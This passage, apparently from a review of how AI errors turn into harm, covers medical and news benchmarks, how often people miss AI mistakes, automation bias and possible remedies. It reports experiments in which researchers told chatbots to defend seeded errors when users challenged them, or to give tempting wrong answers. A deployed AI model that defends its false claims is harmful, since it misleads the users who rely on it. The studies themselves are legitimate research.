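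### Severe errors in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who has had a dangerous reaction to an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. One model advised cancelling the dose and urgently consulting an allergy specialist. Another advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion.

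The NOHARM benchmark contains 100 such cases, based on real requests from primary-care doctors to specialists. Wu and colleagues compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and had three doctors independently rate each one from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings closer to the middle indicate moderate harm, mild harm or uncertainty. The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions.

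An error counts as severe only if all three doctors give it the most extreme rating; otherwise it drops one grade. This is much stricter than Chen's method, where one opinion was enough. If each doctor independently recognises a truly severe error 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time.

An AI grader then checks which of the listed actions each model recommended. In the 2026 version of the study, it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). This agreement is about whether an answer contains an action, since doctors had already decided how much harm each error could do. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes having a panel of language models judge harm too. This would be cheaper, but the panel's harm grades would need to be compared with doctors'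 grades separately.

The first version of NOHARM tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in about 22%. Omissions made up half of all harmful errors but 77% of the severe ones. The 2026 version included newer models and tools that search medical references. The share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

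Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing except reassurance. In the first version, this adviser made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model. A test that looked only for dangerous recommendations would have given it a perfect score. The worst models made more severe errors in total, though, with about 40 across the 100 cases compared with the adviser's 29.

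Part of the high share of omissions comes from the test itself. Omissions would make up 64% of severe errors even for a reference model that chose actions at random. The AI grader also often marks an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues caution that their rates apply to the selected cases and are not rates of harm in real clinics. A doctor who treats an answer as one suggestion among several may well order the missing test anyway.

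Ordinary benchmarks predicted these results only moderately well. Across the 31 models, NOHARM's safety score, which weights errors by severity, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Each of these two benchmarks therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. MedQA, which is based on medical exams, had no significant correlation with safety. A buyer could use general test scores to rule out weak models but would need a harm test to choose between good ones.

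The 2026 version has a different main score, which uses the weights of 1, 8 and 24 from the table of imaginary assistants. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models. That is a good reason to use them for ranking models, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the score should not be read as an amount of harm.

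Ten doctors who worked on 30 of the cases without AI scored 9.7 percentage points lower on safety than the best model. In a later experiment, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans when they had access to AI, although many left out good suggestions it made.

### Misleading news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, has graded errors outside medicine, in answers about the news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants. The questions included who the Pope was and why the US had bombed Yemen. Journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and other criteria, without knowing which assistant had written each one. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead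 the reader.

The reported error rate depends on how serious an issue must be to count. The journalists found some issue in 81% of answers, a significant issue in 45%, and a significant problem with facts or quotations in 20%. The assistants also rank differently depending on the kind of error. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The first three rows are calculated from the published counts.

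| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing, but it had the fewest serious factual errors. Someone who believes whatever the assistant writes may therefore be better off with Gemini than with ChatGPT, though someone who checks the sources would have more trouble with Gemini. The assistants have changed since these tests in May and June 2025, so the figures are more useful for learning how to grade errors than for choosing an assistant.

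The EBU's grades don't measure how much harm an error could do. A reader misled about how many countries will host the World Cup loses very little, while one misled about a voting deadline could miss the chance to vote. Both errors would count as significant on the EBU's scale. The journalists who graded the answers also worked for broadcasters with a stake in how assistants use their content. Project teams checked every issue marked as significant, but the methodology appendix doesn't report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same grade.

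### How many dangerous errors hurt someone?

Researchers can learn how often potential harm becomes actual harm only by counting errors and injuries among the same people. David Bates and colleagues did this in *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995). Pharmacists reported errors in drug orders at a Boston hospital, and nurses searched patients' charts for more. Two reviewers then independently decided whether each suspected incident had injured the patient or only could have.

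MDedge's *Digital Prescribing Reduces Errors on Many Levels* reports 530 errors in more than 10,000 orders. Five of the errors injured a patient, and another 35 could have. Bates said that about one error in 100 caused an injury and seven in 100 had the potential to. Because there were only five injuries, the true share of errors that cause injury could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%.

*The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* used the same categories for inpatients in Japan and reports very different results.

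| | Boston | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 530 | 398 |
| No potential to injure | 490 (92%) | 46 (12%) |
| Could have injured but did not | 35 (7%) | 186 (47%) |
| Injured the patient | 5 (1%) | 166 (42%) |

Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Almost all the Boston errors were too trivial to hurt anyone, while most of the Japanese ones were potentially dangerous. Leaving out the trivial errors narrows the gap, but of the errors that could injure someone, one in eight did so in Boston and nearly one in two in Japan.

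These ratios are a poor guide to AI errors. A benchmark that counts every small slip will produce a much lower ratio of injuries to errors than one that counts only dangerous advice, even if the same number of people are hurt. Hospital staff normally carry out a drug order unless somebody stops it, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can ignore its advice but has no nurse or pharmacist to catch a mistake. Reviewers who see only the written record can also overestimate or underestimate the harm to the patient.

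Anyone who uses such a ratio also needs to know which steps it covers. Bates counted injuries among all errors, including those that staff caught in time, so his one in 100 combines the miss rate, the share of missed errors acted on and the chance of harm (m × a × h in the five-factor formula). An estimator who used it for h alone, and then multiplied by m and a, would count the same safeguards twice. Even when used correctly, the two ratios give very different forecasts for an assistant that made 10,000 errors. The Boston ratio gives about 100 injuries and the Japanese one about 4,200.

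## Measuring how many errors people miss

A wrong answer does no harm if the reader spots the mistake and discards the answer. To estimate the miss rate (m in the five-factor formula), researchers choose outputs they know are wrong, give them to people, and record what the people do with them. Three experiments published in 2025, which covered different tasks and kinds of error, found miss rates from about 31% to 100%.

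### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI to get something done, such as choosing a product or finding health advice. It separates three things that these studies often conflate. *Skepticism* means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. *Verification* means checking it against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error. *Reliance* means letting the answer affect a decision.

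The table shows six ways the woman on warfarin could respond when an assistant wrongly tells her to take two tablets.

| Response | Doubts it? | Checks it? | Relies on it? | Missed error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two without a second thought | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has doubts but takes two anyway | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misreads the leaflet and takes two | Yes | Yes, but fails | Yes | Yes |
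| Believes the answer but falls asleep | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has doubts and ignores the answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finds the right advice in the leaflet | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A study that records only whether the woman took two tablets can't show what would have helped her. A warning might help a woman who had no doubts, but one who misread the leaflet needs a clearer leaflet. Such a study also treats falling asleep the same as rejecting the answer. In the table, four of the six responses are misses, but only three lead to a double dose. The share of wrong answers that people rely on is therefore m × a, and anyone who uses that share as m in an estimate will count a twice.

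Most studies measure only reliance. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, ten examine reliance alone, six also examine verification, and two also examine skepticism. When a design change reduces reliance in one of those ten, researchers can only infer that people became more doubtful or checked more.

None of the studies compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one in the same experiment, so they don't show whether people check a medicine dose more carefully than the price of a museum ticket. If people do, an average miss rate will overstate harm.

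### Designing a detection study

Researchers first have to decide where the errors will come from. If they insert the errors themselves, which is called seeding, they can choose the type and severity and show everyone the same mistakes. But they have to confirm that each altered output contains the intended error and no others. For *Critical or Compliant?*, two people checked the altered texts and found the intended error in 95.8% of them and an unintended one in 3.3%.

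Natural errors, which the assistant makes on its own, are closer to the errors users encounter. But researchers have to find them, and two participants who word the same question differently may not get the same error. One compromise is to collect real errors from logs, have experts grade them, and show every participant the same ones.

Participants should have a goal other than finding mistakes, because people seldom stop to judge whether something is true unless prompted. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin recruited 196 students for a difficult quiz. They told the students who had a chatbot that they were helping to test its usability, and asked them to get the best grade they could. On 9 of the 30 questions, the chatbot made a false claim that matched one of the four possible answers, so choosing that answer suggested that the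 student had relied on the chatbot. A control group took the quiz without a chatbot.

The students were probably more watchful than ordinary users because of this design. They had to rate the quality of every chatbot response before choosing an answer, and they found out immediately whether they were right, whereas someone at home who gets a false answer may never find out.

A realistic share of wrong outputs also matters, since people may become less careful when errors are rare. But the rarer the errors, the more participants a study needs. If 20 people each review 18 outputs and four of the 18 are wrong, researchers can observe 80 encounters with an error. If only 5% are wrong, they can observe 18 encounters, and they would need about 89 participants to observe 80.

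Researchers need a record of what participants open, copy, change and decide. They can ask participants about their doubts afterwards, but asking during the task alerts them that something may be wrong. The record should also cover correct outputs, because people sometimes reject those.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. In a simulation, each doctor read 18 patient messages, edited the AI drafts as needed and sent them.

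Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor caught all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unedited.

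At least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that used the share of edited drafts as evidence of careful checking would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

The doctors' opinions of the drafts did not indicate how well they had checked them. In a survey after the task, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate.

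There is also no sign that the doctors caught potentially fatal errors more often than typing errors. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) missed the child's diabetic emergency. But four errors are too few to establish a pattern.

The two-thirds figure fits the definition of m well, because it counts errors that remained in the sent message whether or not the doctor had doubts. But it is imprecise. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if all 80 encounters were independent, which they aren't, because each doctor supplied four. The doctors may also have been less careful because they knew no real patient was waiting for a reply, or more careful because they were taking part in a study.

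Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing replies themselves. Patients may also avoid harm from an error the doctor missed, as when a mother reads about stomach viruses but takes her child to hospital anyway. Anyone who estimates harm from the doctors' miss rate has to account for that possibility in a later factor.

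### Choosing a car and planning a trip

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) studied an error that the AI made on its own. In spring 2023, 90 participants were asked to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, they compared two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, while 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models.

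The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks, and the AI users worked about twice as fast. In the last task, GPT-3.5 often gave the cargo space of a 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the back seats up, although the task required the figure with the seats folded down. On this task, 93% of the search engine users chose the right car, compared with 47% of the AI users.

The 47% figure depends on how often the tool was wrong and how often people missed the error. The tool gave 27 of the 51 people a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 all got a right answer and chose correctly. The miss rate was therefore 100%, although with only 27 people the true rate could be as low as about 87%. None of the 27 asked a follow-up question about a particular car or measurement.

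They had little reason to be suspicious, because a wrong figure for cargo space looks just like a right one. Only someone who looked it up would have caught the error. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often people check a plausible number without being prompted. The AI users and the search engine users rated their tools equally reliable, and the AI users enjoyed theirs more.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model had given them a low probability. On the difficult task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% when the tool also marked high-probability figures in green.

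Highlighting made people check more, mostly where they needed to. In the second task, where the tool was largely right, 24 participants with highlighting began by asking for a full comparison, and they made five meaningful follow-up queries. In the third task, where the tool was often wrong, 31 began that way and made 15 such queries.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded much more of what people did. They gave 77 participants from two universities a GPT-4 chatbot with seeded errors and up to 15 minutes for each task.

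| Task | Seeded errors | Way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with false reasons | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts | Read the article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as admission prices | Search online |

A browser extension logged every click, scroll, copy, paste and deletion, and any pause longer than three seconds. In the trip task, participants whose plans contained many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once. Those with fewer errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary task, participants who read the instructions and article closely at the start tended to keep fewer errors.

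Some people the chatbot misled had doubted it. In the survival task, nine participants in a group that relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time and then questioned it. One participant who had argued with it reported that "it convinced me." These participants tried to verify the answer by asking the same chatbot that had made the mistake. Liu and colleagues had instructed it to defend its errors, so an assistant that admits mistakes when challenged might mislead fewer people this way.

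The logs are better evidence of how people miss errors than of how many they miss. For the summary and the trip, the researchers divided the number of errors in a participant's finished work by the number the researchers had seeded. Someone who was shown only 8 of the 20 false travel details and kept 6 would score 30%, despite missing 75% of the errors they were shown. A short summary could also leave out an error that its writer never noticed. The time limit further complicates the measurement, because people in a hurry may copy more and check less even if they don't trust the chatbot.

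### Errors that readers overlook

People find it harder to notice that something is missing than that something is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* tested this with 800 online participants. Each saw a picture of a social situation with an AI's moral judgement about it and the AI's reasoning, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
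|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or fact (omission) | 39.4% |
| Invented detail (hallucination) | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Participants missed about 61% of omissions, roughly twice the rate for the other two types of error. These rates are probably lower than in ordinary use, because the question told participants there might be an error. But some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to need stating, which would make the measured rate for omissions too high.

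People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as those who read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. How much users trust the AI after reading a flawed answer therefore depends mainly on whether they noticed the flaw.

The overall miss rate depends on the mix of errors. In a study with equal numbers of the three types, people would miss about 42% of errors. If omissions made up 60% of an assistant's errors and the other types 20% each, the figure would be 49%. The second mix may be more realistic, since omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six AI models the researchers examined. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, so using an average miss rate could understate the harm.

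AI checkers also miss errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. A second model can catch many errors that a person misses, but it may overlook the same omissions.

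### Poor judgement or reluctance to object

Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged correct passages. A reviewer could catch all 100 errors by objecting to every sentence, without being able to tell which ones were wrong. Researchers who study human readers therefore need two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that people object to, which is one minus the miss rate. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct outputs that they object to.

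Signal detection theory combines these rates into separate measures of how well people tell correct from incorrect and how willing they are to object. Psychologists have long used it to study perception and memory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reader some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but the two sets of feelings overlap, because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reader objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, two formulas describe the reader:

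d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who can't tell errors from correct material, and rises as they improve. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies halfway between the curves, and higher when the reader needs more suspicion before objecting.

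Biro's doctors caught a third of the faulty drafts, so H is 1/3. The two published summaries of the study don't give a false alarm rate (F), so this example assumes the doctors wrongly changed 5% of the sound drafts. Then z(H) is −0.43 and z(F) is −1.64, which makes d′ about 1.2 and c about 1.0. On these figures, the doctors could somewhat distinguish sound drafts from faulty ones but were reluctant to object.

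That conclusion depends on the assumed 5%. The 20 doctors saw 14 sound drafts each, or 280 in all. In the table, the miss rate stays at two thirds, and only the number of sound drafts the doctors wrongly corrected changes.

| Sound drafts wrongly corrected | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 5% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 56 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 93 | 33% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

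The doctors in the top row judge drafts fairly well but rarely flag problems, while those in the bottom row do no better than chance at picking out the bad drafts. The miss rate can't distinguish between these groups, but they need different help. The first group might do better with more time or an easier way to flag a problem. The second group needs better information, such as the relevant part of the patient's record beside the draft.

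Researchers should also count a change as a false alarm only if it treats a correct statement as wrong. A doctor who edits a correct draft just to make it friendlier has not raised a false alarm.

*Critical or Compliant?* gives a false alarm rate of 15.5%, the share of participants who reported an error in sound reasoning. Using that rate, d′ is about 0.7 for omissions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 1.5 for contradictions. Readers therefore had difficulty telling an incomplete argument from a complete one. Reluctance to complain can't explain why d′ is lower for omissions, because all three figures use the same false alarm rate.

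The researchers also tried different instructions for AI checkers, and the results show how a higher hit rate can mislead.

| Instruction to the checker | Omissions caught | Sound reasoning flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General request to find errors | 31% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Request with a list of error types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Request aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

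Listing the types of error made the checker much better at telling sound reasoning from incomplete reasoning. The checker caught the most errors when asked specifically about omissions, but only because it became far more likely to object overall. Someone who saw only the hit rates would choose the wrong instruction if false alarms did serious harm.

People's existing opinions can also affect whether they object to an error. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to tell true from false, the general threshold for calling something true, and the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* who agreed more with the AI's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error in its reasoning. A detection study should therefore include some errors that participants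 would like to believe, such as wrongly advising that a worrying symptom can wait.

These formulas can give unusable results in small studies. If people miss every error, as Spatharioti's 27 participants did, H is zero and z(H) is minus infinity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which uses the same measures to study when models refuse requests, applies a standard correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, and makes the same adjustment for false alarms. For Spatharioti's participants, this would change H from 0 to 1.8%. Four errors per doctor are also too few to calculate a useful d′ for each doctor, since each hit rate can take only five values.

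Reluctance to correct drafts can be reasonable. Suppose doctors with a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 1.0 review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. They catch 17 errors and wrongly correct 48 sound drafts. If they lowered their threshold to the halfway point (c = 0), they would catch 36 errors but wrongly correct about 258 sound drafts, or about 11 more needless corrections for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed emergencies, but not if they are misspellings. If better information instead raised d′ to 2, the doctors could catch 32 errors while still wrongly correcting only 48 sound drafts.

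## What makes people miss more or fewer errors

Researchers can use the miss rate measured in one group of people to help predict another group's only if they know what raises or lowers it. They have studied the reader's expertise, the wording of the answer and on-screen help. People may also miss a larger share of errors when the assistant is wrong less often, which would limit how much a better model reduces harm.

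### Automation bias

People tend to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision-support software.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automation bias in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, even though the engine's gauges look normal, makes an error of commission. A pilot who overlooks a real fault because no warning sounded makes an error of omission.

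AI can also lead doctors to miss problems it doesn't flag. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain.

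In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. An estimate of the harm an assistant adds should therefore account for the bad advice its users would otherwise have taken from people.

### Does expertise protect people?

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard label that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

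| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave the right category more often than their colleagues did, but still gave the wrong one more than half the time.

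The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and changed about 20% of the right ones, so their changes were a poor sign of which suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category, so the true miss rates could be somewhat lower than the 80%, 75% and 55% that the table implies.

No group read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored between the two.

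In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. The table covers scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers | Rated the scan clear without AI | Rated the scan clear with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
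| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

In this experiment, the false findings had no overall effect on the very experienced readers. But there were only three such readers, and each percentage comes from 30 readings. Expertise helped in both experiments, but by very different amounts, and neither included enough experts to give a reliable estimate of how much it helps.

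Doctors can also train specifically in using AI. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi's team recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received these unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

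Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of each error, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If the errors did not lower accuracy in those cases, the doctors got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of 29 points. Some doctors also never saw the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did would be roughly 41 points.

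The course clearly did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Experience with patients may not be enough protection either, since health workers in a Nigerian trial did not filter out a chatbot's poor advice.

### Fluent and confident answers

Language models often write wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones, and many people suspect that this makes errors harder to catch. Confident prose can't be the only reason people miss errors, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions that were just categories on a scale. To find out whether it makes people miss more errors, researchers would have to change the wording while keeping the answer the same.

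In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers give some indication of how likely it is to be right, but users normally see only the text.

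Blanchard and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, which helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiments isolated length and expressed confidence, two parts of what people usually mean by fluency, but measured only what people believed about the answers.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their participants solved puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a famous example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

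Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 had no chatbot.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

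Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did so and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, which is their miss rate. But many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, since people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If all of that drop came from puzzles on which people consulted it, the chatbot lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, far less than a reader might infer from the miss rate.

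The chatbot helped on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. People who could use it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who couldn't. If people used it the same way whatever its error rate, it would have had to be wrong about 64% of the time to do more harm than good. That threshold would be much lower for tasks that people usually get right by themselves.

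People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%). Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In a second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice.

None of this isolates the effect of fluency. The chatbot presented right and wrong answers in the same confident style, and no group saw the same answers written hesitantly or badly. Qazi's trial doesn't isolate it either, because both groups of doctors read a chatbot's prose and only the content differed.

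### Warnings, explanations and sources

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, achieved this. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%). Their d′, a measure of how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people using an assistant at home usually get neither.

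General warnings are much easier to provide, but they have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims still influenced them just as much.

Even strong warnings about an AI system can fail to help people catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even though researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study, researchers tried to shift radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand and saw no significant difference in their errors. A likely reason is that a general message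 doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so people who take it seriously can only become more suspicious of every answer.

Explanations can make people miss more errors. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People who saw an explanation also asked fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself.

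But Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when people solve mazes with an AI's advice. The difference may be that anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, while a paragraph of medical reasoning can feel complete without being any easier to check. Sources help for a similar reason, since they save readers a search.

Checking does not always help people catch errors, however. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to judge a GPT-4 model's answers to 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They were correct on about 74% of the questions, while accepting every answer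 would have scored 75%.

Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation of the model's answer. That is reasonable if a thorough search would have turned up such evidence, but these people were researching subjects they didn't know. Half of all participants also received a list of research questions written by the model, which did not help. For the answers the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Doctors checking a familiar drug dose might do much better because they know the subject.

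Users could instead learn where a model tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a model's failures helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report that teaching people a model's weak spots helped them predict when it would fail, but did not make their final answers more accurate. A person may correctly distrust an answer without being able to produce a better one. This does not count as a missed error in a harm estimate, but what happens next depends on whether the person can get help elsewhere.

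This remedy may also become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. A user who learned to watch for that one type would have no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

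Software can also make people think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some first had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. But participants rated the question about changing a step as more helpful, so developers who choose prompts by user preference may pick the less effective one.

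### Ratings for each answer

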